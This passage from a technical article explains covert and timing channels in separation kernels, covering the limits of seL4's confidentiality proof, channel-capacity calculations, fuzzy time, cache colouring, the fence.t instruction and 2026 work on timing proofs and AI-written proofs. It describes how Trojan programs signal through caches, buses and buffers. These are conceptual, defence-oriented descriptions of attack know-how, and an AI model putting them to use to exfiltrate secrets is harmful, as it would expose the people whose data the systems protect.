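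Interrupt delivery was another problem, because the kernel does not isolate one domain's device interrupts from another's. The proof assumes that only the timer can interrupt. Drivers for other devices have to keep checking them for new data, which is common practice in separation kernels.

The team already knew that synchronous messages carry information both ways, because the sender has to wait until the receiver is ready. The policy must therefore allow any two domains that communicate this way to influence each other. The proof still had to show that these messages leak no information to a third domain.

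### What the theorem leaves out

Murray and colleagues say their result covers "confidentiality on storage channels and logical time". Logical time is the count of timer ticks, so the theorem does not cover a receiver who measures time more finely. The table lists this and other gaps.

| Outside the proof | How information could pass | Remedy or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared caches and devices | H changes their contents, and L times its own accesses | Flush caches at each switch or divide them between domains |
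| Time-slice overrun | H makes a system call just before its turn ends, so L starts late | Refuse system calls near the end of a turn |
| Direct memory access | A device reads or writes memory without the processor's protection checks | Disable it |
| Several processor cores | Domains run at the same time instead of in turn | Use a single processor |
| Registers that the kernel never reads | The kernel fails to clear them, so L finds H's data there | Check the hardware model against the actual processor |

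The overrun happens because the kernel ignores interrupts while it handles a call. If the timer goes off during H's call, the switch to L has to wait until the kernel finishes or reaches a point where it checks for interrupts. H can vary this delay by choosing a long call or a short one. To close the channel completely, the kernel would need a reliable upper limit on how long each call can take, and would have to refuse any call when less than that much time remained before the switch.

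Registers missing from the hardware model can create a storage channel, as opposed to a timing channel. Suppose someone moves seL4 to a processor with such registers. H could store a secret in one of them, and if the kernel did not clear it at the switch, L could read it. Refinement does not rule this out, because the kernel never reads the register and so never makes a visible choice based on it. The theorem could still hold for the model even though the real machine had this channel.

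The proof also assumes that the compiler, the boot code, the hardware and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. On some architectures, an automatic tool now checks the compiled kernel, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The developers also acknowledge that the hardware model does not include every information channel.

In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought that nobody could fully rule out timing channels on ordinary hardware, though other researchers have since begun to add timing to the seL4 proofs. Refinement is not enough for timing either. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) explains that two programs can behave identically while touching different memory addresses, and those addresses affect the cache.

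### Verified kernels and hypervisors in 2026

The seL4 proofs now cover more hardware and allow more flexible systems. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs, announced that it had proved confidentiality for the kernel on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture. It had proved functional correctness there in 2024 and integrity in 2025. The confidentiality theorem still covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels.

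Proofcraft has also relaxed the fixed schedule. Developers previously had to compile one schedule into the kernel for the lifetime of the system. Since June 2026, a system can switch between several fixed schedules. It might use long turns while virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards, so that each domain can respond quickly. A change of schedule is visible to every domain, so a system that let H's secret data trigger one would give H a new way to signal.

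For machines with several cores, the company is working on proofs for a setup where each core runs its own copy of seL4. This prevents two cores from changing the same kernel's data at once, but it doesn't by itself stop programs on different cores from competing for a shared cache.

Cloud providers generally separate customers with a hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization protects a virtual machine even from the hypervisor by encrypting the virtual machine's memory. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of confidentiality and integrity for this platform, using a refinement-based method. The paper's conclusion makes no claim about timing. Encryption hides the contents of memory but not how long reads take, so "confidentiality" here may not include protection against prime-and-probe.

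According to Murray and colleagues, Barthe and others had already analysed cache leakage in a hypervisor, but for an idealised model with no proof connecting it to running code. The seL4 proof covered the code but left out the cache.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about code now take much less effort to produce than in 2013. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model, Claude, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The company worked with Theorem, a formal-methods firm.

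The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes. Such a test covers only the inputs it tries. Claude proved that the test program would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant, a separate program, checked them.

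The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. These totals are not directly comparable with the 27,756 lines for seL4, which rely on a much shorter specification and years of earlier proofs. But the 123 libraries took a few weeks of work, far less than the 25 person-years for one kernel.

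The properties are different, however, because "this program never crashes" describes one run at a time. A library could satisfy it and still copy a customer's data into a stranger's file, as long as it exited normally. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and OpenNET notes that they do not cover abnormal behaviour by real hardware. They are therefore not evidence that the 123 libraries avoid leaking secrets, through timing or in any other way.

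AI systems have also proved secrecy properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied Google DeepMind's AI agents to the machine code of libsignal, the standard implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of checked proof. The properties they proved include secrecy for the handshake that sets up a conversation, and forward secrecy, which keeps past messages safe if an attacker later steals the keys. These properties concern the protocol's messages and keys, not whether two programs can signal through a shared cache.

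The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Proving properties of machine code at least removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the architecture of most desktop and server processors.

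Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI takes over more of the proof writing, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. The seL4 project supports their argument. An AI system could probably have done much of the 51 person-months of work, but it would have proved the same theorem unless somebody told it to include the cache in the model.

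A proof can also omit software closer to the program than the hardware, such as a language runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a researcher fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib. He found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The program needs that runtime to run.

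## Measuring how much a channel leaks

A system either satisfies noninterference or doesn't, and an ordinary machine whose users share hardware and can read a clock almost never does. Gligor concluded that covert channels will appear in any system that lets domains share processors, buses and memory, however carefully its designers specify it. But an engineer who knows only that a channel exists can't tell whether it would leak an encryption key in a second or a century, so in practice people also ask how many bits per second it can carry.

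### Mutual information and capacity

The tools for answering this come from Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He measured uncertainty in bits, as a quantity called entropy. If a signal X takes each value x with probability P(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy H of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. This H is unrelated to the domain H in earlier examples.

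Mutual information is the average number of bits that one observation tells the receiver about what the sender sent. It equals the receiver's uncertainty before the observation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose the sender picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and the receiver reads the right value three times out of four. The receiver's uncertainty about the value falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so each observation carries 0.19 bits.

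A sender can often send more information by using some signals more often than others. A channel's capacity is the highest rate the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each signal. It is measured in bits per signal or, allowing for the time each signal takes, in bits per second. With suitable codes, a sender can get as close to capacity as he likes with very few errors, but he cannot reliably exceed it. Official documents often call capacity "bandwidth".

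Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, connected these measures to noninterference. He proved that if a sender does not interfere with a receiver, the mutual information between them is zero, provided that the sender's inputs are independent of everyone else's. The converse is false. In his example, a machine holds a single bit that any of three users can flip and the receiver can read. The sender interferes with the receiver, because deleting one of the sender's flips changes the reading. But if a third user flips the bit at random, so that an odd and an even number of flips are equally likely, the receiver learns nothing about the sender from the reading.

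Noninterference is the more cautious test because it does not rely on the third user to keep his flips secret. If he tells the receiver how often he flipped the bit, a full bit gets through. Gligor's guide is similarly cautious and tells analysts to calculate capacity as if the sender and receiver had the machine to themselves.

### Signals that take different times

On a real machine, a 0 and a 1 often take different times to send. For example, a request that fails may return sooner than one that succeeds. If the channel has no noise and signal i takes time tᵢ, Shannon showed that its capacity is log₂ x, where x is the largest root of

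Σ x^(−tᵢ) = 1.

Suppose a channel has two signals, which take 1 and 2 units of time. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that last exactly t units. Each message ends either in the short signal, with t − 1 units before it, or in the long one, with t − 2 units before it, so N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). This gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and the count eventually grows by a constant factor x per unit. Substituting x^t for N(t) and dividing by x^t gives x^(−1) + x^(−2) = 1. The positive root is about 1.618, and its base-2 logarithm gives a capacity of about 0.694 bits per unit, or 694 bits per second if the unit is a millisecond.

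Using the two signals equally often would send 1 bit every 1.5 units on average, or about 0.67 bits per unit. The best code achieves a slightly higher rate by using the short signal about 62 per cent of the time.

Gligor's guide applies a version of this method to Secure Xenix, a Unix-like system with military-style controls. The sender either fills a table of files in use or leaves room in it, and the receiver detects the signal by trying to open a file. On an IBM PS/2, each signal took between 18 and 30 milliseconds, depending partly on the signal before it. The capacity was 47.63 bits per second, and a simpler formula based on the average time gave 47.28.

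A rate based on the average signal time can fall well below the true capacity when designers deliberately slow one signal. A common defence is to delay the error message that a program gets when a resource runs out, because honest programs rarely receive it. Suppose this stretches the long signal in the first example from 2 units to 100. The average time gives a rate of 0.02 bits per unit, but the true capacity is 0.049, because the sender can use the slow signal sparingly. Making that signal 50 times slower cuts the capacity only about fourteenfold.

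### Noise and fuzzy time

Another defence is to add noise. If a channel carries R raw bits per second and flips a fraction p of them at random, its capacity is

C = R(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The table shows the result for a channel that carries 1,000 raw bits per second.

| Fraction of bits flipped | Capacity, bits per second |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 531 |
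| 0.25 | 189 |
| 0.40 | 29 |
| 0.45 | 7.2 |
| 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0 |

Capacity reaches zero only when exactly half the bits are wrong. If more than half are wrong, the receiver can flip every bit. Even with 49 per cent wrong, the remaining 0.29 bits per second would carry a 64-bit key in under four minutes.

The best-known attempt to use noise was fuzzy time, which Hu, of the Digital Equipment Corporation, described in 1991. He developed it for the VAX security kernel, a virtual machine monitor the company was designing to meet the highest US security rating. The problem was a covert channel through a memory bus that several processors shared. During each millisecond, a sender could flood the bus with requests or leave it alone, and a receiver on another processor could detect the difference by timing its own requests. This channel carried more than 1,000 bits per second.

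The receiver needs a clock to measure speed, so Hu made every clock unreliable. The kernel held back timer interrupts, disk replies and anything else that could mark time, and delivered them at random moments, on average about 20 milliseconds apart. The receiver then got about 50 signals per second, and the sender couldn't tell when each one began. Hu reported that the channel's rate fell below 10 bits per second and that the method used 5 to 6 per cent of processor time.

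Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, pointed out that this figure came from attacks that Hu's team had written and timed. The rate an attack achieves is only a lower bound on the capacity, because a cleverer attacker might do better. Gray tried to calculate the capacity but found the problem intractable, because even for a tenth of a second he would have had to find the best way to choose among 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of signals. Trostle's *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (1993) analysed a model of such a system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

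Gray proposed a method that is easier to analyse. Every 10 milliseconds, the system randomly chooses whether the processors compete for the bus as usual or take fixed turns. Assuming that the sender can produce 100 distinguishable loads, the channel's capacity is just under 700 bits per second when the processors always compete. The capacity falls almost in proportion to the share of time they spend taking turns, and reaches zero when they always do. At that point, though, the method no longer adds noise, and each processor gets a fixed share of the bus even when it doesn't need it.

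Fuzzy time also denies legitimate programs an accurate clock, which Gray thought might make it unusable for real-time systems. Ge and colleagues consider it impractical to keep attackers from accessing real time except in extremely constrained settings. Randomness works better where programs do not need the information it hides. For example, many Unix systems number new processes in order, so a receiver can create two processes and see from their numbers whether the sender created one in between. Gligor estimates that this channel carries 10 to 500 bits per second, and writes that assigning the numbers at random can make it negligible with almost no downside.

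### Testing for a leak

When researchers can't calculate a channel's capacity, they estimate its mutual information from measurements. Ge and colleagues run a sender that transmits a long random series of known inputs, and record the times the receiver measures. But a finite sample almost always shows some mutual information, even when there is no channel, because a few inputs will happen to coincide with unusually long or short times.

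They therefore estimate how much mutual information to expect from chance. They shuffle the measured times so that each is paired with a random input, which destroys any real connection, and recalculate the mutual information. After 100 shuffles, they use a 95 per cent confidence interval to set a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. If the original estimate is above that limit, they conclude that the channel leaks.

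An estimate is evidence of a leak only if it exceeds the limit expected from chance. On one x86 processor with defences switched on, the estimate for the cache of address translations was 16.8 millibits (thousandths of a bit) per input. This was below the chance limit of 23.9, so it was no evidence of a leak. The estimate for the second-level data cache was 50.5 millibits, well above its limit of 3.7, so that cache was still leaking.

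A result below the limit does not prove that a channel is closed. As with Hu's measurements, a cleverer attack or a larger sample might still reveal a leak.

Ge and colleagues treat any channel under 1 millibit as closed or negligible, but a channel that small can still leak data if it is used often. In one experiment, a sender signalled through its choice of system calls at 0.79 bits per round, or 395 bits per second at 500 rounds per second. Their defences cut this to 0.6 millibits per round, which is above the chance limit of 0.1 millibits. If that estimate is right, the channel carries 0.3 bits per second, about as much as the 1,000-bit channel with 49 per cent of its bits flipped.

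### Official limits

The US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, known as the Orange Book, set numerical limits on covert-channel rates. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes any rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, given the drawbacks of reducing them further. It also recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that can exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

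Based on these figures, Gligor's guide recommends that designers eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second where they can, and try to slow the rest to 1 bit per second or less. They should audit those that remain above 0.1 and ignore any below it. Auditing is a weak safeguard. The guide acknowledges that a covert signal may look like ordinary activity in a log, and that a sender can encrypt the data first to hide what has leaked.

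The guide also acknowledges that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1. Current US guidance leaves more to the organisation. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a page on the federal catalogue of security controls, organisations applying the relevant control search for covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. None of the catalogue's low, moderate or high baselines includes this control.

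### The size of the secret

Two examples in Gligor's guide show why a single limit cannot work. In the first, a system holds up to 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection. The guide considers that rate tolerable because an attacker who wanted much of the collection would have to run the channel long enough for auditors to notice. In the second, a system creates 64-bit keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, 5 million times lower than the rate it tolerates for the images.

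The time needed is roughly the size of the secret divided by the rate:

| Secret | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer (1 bit) | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| 64-bit key | 11 minutes | 64 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| 256-bit key | 43 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| One satellite image | 243 days | 24 days | 5.8 hours |

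A slow channel may be tolerable if the secret expires before it can leak. But a session key may still be valuable after the session if an attacker has recorded the messages it decrypts.

For very short secrets, capacity can be the wrong measure, because it describes the average rate over unlimited time. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a noiseless channel whose first bit takes 1 clock tick and whose later bits each take twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is zero, but it delivers 4 bits in the first 15 ticks. They propose that designers also specify how many bits may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* likewise separates systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak would.

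### The case against shared processors

Moskowitz and Kang believed that practical high-security systems could never eliminate all covert channels. For instance, a low-level program that sends data to a high-level one needs acknowledgements that the data arrived, but the high-level program can leak information back by varying when it sends each acknowledgement. Their "pump" reduces this leak while keeping the transfer reliable. It stores the data in a buffer and sends the acknowledgements itself, after random delays based on the high-level program's recent response times.

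Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, rejected this kind of compromise for most systems. They doubted that many security officers worry about how quickly data leak rather than whether they leak at all. They accepted slow channels for tactical data that soon stop being secret, and for data whose loss an organisation can price. For other data, they argued, delays and noise only make a spy wait. In their example, a channel delivers one bit about every 17 minutes, and a quarter of the bits are wrong. A spy who keeps asking the same yes-or-no question can be 99 per cent sure of the answer in about five hours.

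They traced most covert channels to the way systems share out resources, and described two compromises between wasteful fixed shares and letting domains borrow idle time freely from each other:

- Delayed allocation lets a higher level borrow from a lower one. The lower level gets its time back after the same delay whether or not anyone had borrowed it, so it learns nothing.
- Manual allocation changes the shares only in response to people's actions, such as logging in, which a Trojan horse cannot imitate.

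Delayed allocation depends on information being allowed to flow upward. Two cloud customers who are not allowed to influence each other at all cannot lend each other time this way, because the borrower would learn how busy the lender was.

Proctor and Neumann concluded that, even with these methods, a general-purpose processor shared between levels would be either insecure or impractical. They wanted each processor to serve a single level, with levels sharing only specially designed disk drives and network equipment.

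Their argument is hard to rebut for small, long-lived secrets, because a limit of 1 bit per second does little to protect a key that stays in use for months. But separate processors are expensive, and Ge and colleagues rule them out for public clouds, whose business depends on keeping hardware busy. Domains can instead keep sharing a processor while the operating system either partitions the caches or flushes them and pads the time each switch between domains takes.

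## Time protection and proofs that include timing

Ge and colleagues call this combination of measures time protection, after memory protection, which stops one program from reading another's data. The operating system must either divide each piece of shared hardware whose contents affect speed between the domains, or reset it to a fixed state whenever it switches the processor from one domain to another. The time a reset takes can depend on what the last domain did, so the system must also pad each switch to the longest time it could take. The operating system does all this without relying on the programs, because one of them may be a Trojan.

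### Cache colouring and kernel copies

Software can divide the larger caches by controlling which memory each domain gets. A cache uses some bits of a memory address to choose the set that holds a line. In a large cache, some of those bits belong to the page number, which the operating system chooses when it allocates memory. Pages with the same values for those bits map to the same sets and have the same "colour". If H and L never receive pages of the same colour, H's accesses cannot evict L's lines from the cache.

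A cache of size S with w lines per set has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size. Ge and colleagues tested an x86 processor whose second-level (L2) cache holds 256 KiB with 8 lines per set. With the usual 4 KiB pages, that gives 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours. Its first-level (L1) data cache holds 32 KiB, also with 8 lines per set, which gives 32/(8 × 4) = 1 colour, so colouring cannot partition it.

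L1 caches, the cache of address translations and the branch predictors generally choose sets by virtual address, which the operating system does not control, so it has to flush them. On the x86 machine, flushing the L1 caches took up to 27 microseconds, including the slowdown afterwards, while flushing the whole cache hierarchy took up to 520. Flushing also does not stop a spy running on another core at the same time.

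Colouring the programs' memory still leaves the kernel shared. The 395-bit-per-second channel that Ge and colleagues measured through system calls worked even though the two programs had separate colours, because both used the same kernel code. The researchers therefore gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, stored in memory of that domain's colour. On seL4, programs supply the memory for most of the kernel's data, so colouring their memory also separates that data. Only a few items remain shared, such as the scheduler's queues and the pointer to the current thread.

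### One domain switch

When the system starts, an initial program sorts free memory by colour, copies the kernel into each domain's share, starts a program there and exits. Suppose that H is running and the timer signals the end of its turn. The switch to L then goes as follows:

1. The kernel takes its lock and processes the timer tick.
2. It blocks interrupts from H's devices.
3. It switches to L's stack and thread, which also brings L's copy of the kernel into use.
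4. It releases the lock and allows interrupts from L's devices.
5. It flushes the L1 caches, the cache of address translations and the branch predictors.
6. It reads every line of the shared kernel data, so that the next accesses to them take the same time whatever H did.
7. It watches the cycle counter until a preset time has passed since the tick.
8. It sets the timer for L's turn and returns to L's program.

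Without step 2, H could program a device timer to go off during L's turn, and L could read the interruption as a 1.

The wait in step 7 hides how long the flush took. A cache must write modified data back to memory before discarding it, so the flush takes longer if H has written a lot. On the Arm machine, a spy that timed the gap between its turns learned 1.4 bits per signal. With the switch padded to 62.5 microseconds, the estimate fell to 0.21 bits, below the 0.24 that chance alone could produce. This result is weak because the test could have missed a leak of a fifth of a bit. The same test on x86, with padding of 58.8 microseconds, gave 0.6 millibits, equal to the chance limit.

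### What x86 and Arm processors could not reset

Ge and colleagues also ran prime-and-probe attacks on six components. The table gives their estimates in millibits per signal, with the chance limit in brackets. The branch target buffer records where earlier jumps led, and the branch history buffer records which way recent branches went.

| Component | x86, no defence | x86, time protection | Arm, no defence | Arm, time protection |
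|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

The clear failure is the x86 L2 cache. Ge and colleagues attributed its leak to the prefetcher, which fetches data ahead of time. With the data prefetcher switched off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the chance limit of 4.1. The slight leak in the x86 instruction cache probably came from an improvised flush. The machine had no instruction for clearing only the L1 caches, so the kernel read through one cache-sized buffer and jumped through another to try to displace the old contents. This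 works only if the cache discards old lines in the order the programmer expects, and Intel does not document that order.

No Arm estimate exceeds its chance limit, but the branch target buffer result is weak evidence that time protection removed the leak. The chance limit with time protection was about ten times the original leak, so the test would not have detected a leak of the original size.

Time protection stopped a realistic side-channel attack. A spy program on one x86 core monitored the last-level cache while GnuPG, an encryption program, decrypted a file on another core. The gaps between GnuPG's squaring operations were long for a 1 in the secret key and short for a 0. Once the two programs had separate cache colours, the spy program could no longer detect any of GnuPG's cache activity.

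The performance overhead was modest. An unpadded switch took about 30 microseconds on either machine, compared with 271 on x86 and 414 on Arm for a switch that reset everything the processor allowed. Halving the cache and padding the switches slowed one x86 benchmark by 5.5 per cent, but the slowdown was only 0.4 per cent with three quarters of the cache. One Arm benchmark ran faster with time protection because the attacking program could no longer displace its data.

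According to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, later tests in Ge's 2019 thesis found more gaps. An x86 platform and two Arm platforms had no way to flush many components inside the core, and sometimes no way to switch them off. None had a hardware mechanism for waiting until a fixed time.

### The fence.t instruction

Processor designers can supply the missing reset. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) added an instruction called fence.t ("temporal fence") to CVA6, an open-source processor core that uses the RISC-V instruction set. The operating system runs it at every domain switch. The first two of the three versions they built leaked information.

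The first version cleared the L1 caches, the address translations and the branch predictors. This cut the leak through the data cache from 1,629 millibits to 10.7, still above the 1.6 that chance could explain. The cache used a pseudo-random number generator to choose which line to discard, and the flush did not clear the generator's state. H's activity therefore still affected which of L's lines the cache discarded later.

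The second version also cleared the generator and several other small components that the team had identified by hand. This closed most channels, but a leak of 248 millibits sometimes reappeared, depending on the hardware's initial state. The reset signal reached some components later than others, so a component that had not yet been reset could pass information to one that already had been.

The third version, Microreset, clears everything by default and makes exceptions only for what programs are entitled to keep, such as their registers. It has six steps:

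1. Save the address of the next instruction.
2. Write modified cache lines back to memory.
3. Wait for unfinished memory transactions.
4. Overwrite the memory cells that have no reset input, such as those in the caches.
5. Clear all other storage in the core except the listed exceptions.
6. Continue from the saved address.

With Microreset, the estimated leakage through the data cache fell to 21.9 millibits, below a chance limit of 27.8. Wistoff and colleagues tested five components, each with two cache designs, and report that every channel was closed. One estimate was slightly over its limit, at 13.5 millibits against 13.4, but one such result is not surprising in ten tests with a 95 per cent limit.

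Resetting the core without padding made another channel worse. A spy program that timed the switch could learn 1.3 bits per signal before the reset was added and 7.3 afterwards, out of a possible 8. The processor writes modified cache lines back one at a time, so the switch takes longer when there are more of them. When fence.t padded the switch to 22,000 cycles, the estimated leak was 1.4 millibits, below its limit of 1.6.

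At 1 GHz and 1,000 switches a second, the whole procedure takes about 2.1 per cent of processor time. This falls to 0.3 per cent with a cache that sends every write straight to memory, because it never has modified lines to write back. The extra circuitry adds 0.13 per cent to the core's area. Trying to clear the data cache in software instead took about 40,000 cycles per switch and still left a leak of 1,165 millibits.

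CVA6 is a fairly simple in-order core. Wistoff and colleagues expect that separating what to keep from what to clear will be harder in an out-of-order processor, though still feasible. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini published a version for such processors in 2024.

### Turning a timing question into a storage question

Buckley and colleagues found a way to reason about timing channels without knowing how long each instruction takes.

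Proofs that include timing can divide the hardware state that affects speed into three parts: flushable state, such as the L1 caches; partitionable state, such as a coloured L2 cache; and the clock. While L is running, its speed is allowed to depend on all the flushable state, L's own partition and the clock, but not on H's partition.

Suppose two runs differ only in a secret that H holds. At the end of H's turn, the flushable state and the clock may differ between the runs. The flush then gives the flushable state the same contents in both, and the padding brings the clock to the same reading. L's partition is also the same in both if nothing touched it during H's turn. L therefore starts its turn in identical conditions and gets identical timings. This argument doesn't depend on whether a particular load takes 4 cycles or 200.

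The argument depends on L's cache partition staying unchanged during H's turn. Colouring ensures this for H's programs, which can reach only pages of H's colours. But the kernel can reach all of memory. If a system call by H made the kernel read one of L's objects, that read could change which of L's lines were in the cache. The engineer must therefore prove which addresses the kernel touches, which is a question about storage.

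Buckley and colleagues use the set of touched addresses, which contains every address the kernel might access while serving a domain. The kernel must satisfy the partition subset invariant, which requires the physical locations of all these addresses to lie in the running domain's partition. A few addresses that belong to the kernel as a whole need separate treatment.

The set may be larger than necessary. The engineer can include a whole table when the kernel reads only one entry, or a whole object when the kernel reads only part of it. These additions do no harm as long as everything in the set belongs to the running domain.

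### Why the touched addresses survive refinement

The seL4 team removed every visible choice from the specification so that refinement could not introduce leaks. This was impossible for proofs that include timing, because the order of memory accesses affects the caches, and neither the specification nor the C code determines that order.

Buckley and colleagues instead proved their result for every sequence of reads, writes and flushes within the predicted set of addresses. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to touch any of 16 table entries while serving H. The code might stop at the third entry because of H's secret, or read the entries backwards. Either way, it touches only H's partition and flushable state, and the proof covers that sequence. More detailed code can only narrow the range of possible sequences, provided it touches no address outside the predicted set.

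The sequence of accesses may depend only on hardware state that the running domain is allowed to observe. If the order of accesses during L's turn depended on the contents of H's partition, L could learn about H from its own timings.

Under the resulting theorem, which Buckley and colleagues checked in Isabelle/HOL, confidentiality still holds when the model includes caches and the clock, provided the kernel meets four conditions. Its specification must satisfy confidentiality, the set of touched addresses must reveal no secrets to the running domain, every operation must obey the partition subset invariant, and every domain switch must flush and pad correctly. To apply the theorem to seL4, somebody has to prove that seL4 meets these conditions.

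### What the hardware must promise

The theorem also relies on promises about the processor that the instruction set architecture does not make. Ge and colleagues had argued in 2018 for a new hardware–software contract that would include them. In Buckley and colleagues' version, the main requirements are:

- The processor can reset all flushable state, and the time this takes depends only on state inside the core.
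- The operating system can divide the outer caches by colour, and the time an outer cache takes to supply an address depends only on addresses that compete for the same space.
- The processor can wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt.
- Engineers know the longest possible time for each flush, and for any system call or interrupt that begins just before the end of a turn.

This contract lets the manufacturer decide how long an ordinary load takes. But an undocumented prefetcher whose state survives the reset would violate the contract, and the theorem would then not apply to that chip.

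Writing down the requirements exposed a weakness in the original defence. Step 6 of the domain switch reads the shared kernel data to put it into a known cache state, but Buckley and colleagues found that no sequence of ordinary reads can guarantee that state unless the engineer knows exactly how the cache chooses which lines to discard. They concluded that their version of seL4 could avoid the problem by giving each domain its own copy of nearly all the remaining shared data. The only data still shared is a link to the next domain in the schedule, which the kernel always accesses in the same way.

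They also simplified the kernel, which now makes its copies at start-up from a fixed configuration and no longer copies the stack at each switch. To check that the defence still worked, they had a Trojan either make a system call or do nothing while a spy timed the same call. The channel carried 9.6 millibits with a shared kernel, but the estimate fell to 0.1 millibits with separate copies, equal to the chance limit.

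### The seL4 proof in September 2026

Nobody has yet proved that seL4 enforces time protection. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection*, a talk at the seL4 Summit in Vancouver, described a plan with five parts:

| Part of the plan | State in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prove time protection for the abstract specification | In progress |
| Extend refinement to cover touched addresses | A 2025 thesis tried the method on a small part of the kernel |
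| Prove time protection for the C code | Not finished; depends on the two parts above |
| Build communication between domains that does not leak through timing | Prototypes exist; work on new hardware continues |
| Prove that this communication is safe | Still to come |

The first three parts assume that no domain may communicate with any other.

The original approach added a field to the kernel model to record the set of addresses the kernel touched. Each access to a kernel object added an address to this set. The field existed only in the proof, but it conflicted with many of seL4's existing proofs, which rely on reads changing nothing. Sison counted more than 685 broken steps in the proofs of the kernel's basic invariants, access control and information flow, on top of those the team had already repaired. More steps were likely to break at the lower levels, because the executable specification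 and the C code touch addresses that do not appear in the abstract specification.

In the new approach, which records nothing, each domain has a fixed set of permitted addresses, and the team is trying to prove that no reference to a kernel object points outside the running domain's set. If the kernel reaches objects only by following such references, it stays inside the set. *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs* (Nair, 2025) began work on this invariant for the abstract specification, and Sison reported that the proof was still under way. Apart from this invariant, the abstract specification is connected to the conditional theorem.

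For the refinement step to C, Liang placed a check before each access through a pointer, requiring the address to lie in the current domain's partition. The checks exist only in the formal model, so they do not slow the kernel. If the refinement proof shows that no check can fail, the code accesses only permitted addresses. Liang completed such proofs for a few functions that look up and update capabilities, and argued that the method would scale to the whole kernel.

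His proofs assume that a mapping from addresses to domains is available at the level of the C code, although seL4 determines this mapping from the capabilities that programs hold at run time. They also assume that matching functions in the executable specification and the C code access the same objects in the same order.

The new approach looks much more practical than the old one because it leaves the existing proofs largely intact. How long the remaining work will take is hard to judge. The project stopped once when its Australian funding ran out, and restarted in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur.

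### A one-way buffer that leaks backwards

Complete isolation is too strict for a system like Rushby's encryption controller, where Red has to send messages to Crypto. The fastest way to send a lot of data is through shared memory. Suppose Red can write to a buffer there and Crypto can only read it. The policy is Red ⇝ Crypto, so information may flow from Red to Crypto but not back.

Sison showed that such a buffer leaks backwards through the L2 cache. When Crypto reads part of the buffer, the cache makes room by discarding other lines. By timing its own accesses later, Red can tell which parts Crypto has read. A Trojan in Crypto can therefore send Red a secret number by reading that many lines. Crypto writes nothing, and the policy permits every read. Colouring does not help, because each page of the buffer has the same colour whichever domain uses it.

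Sethu (2025), in *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*, looked for a remedy that would work with seL4's existing cache colouring. Sison summarised the options:

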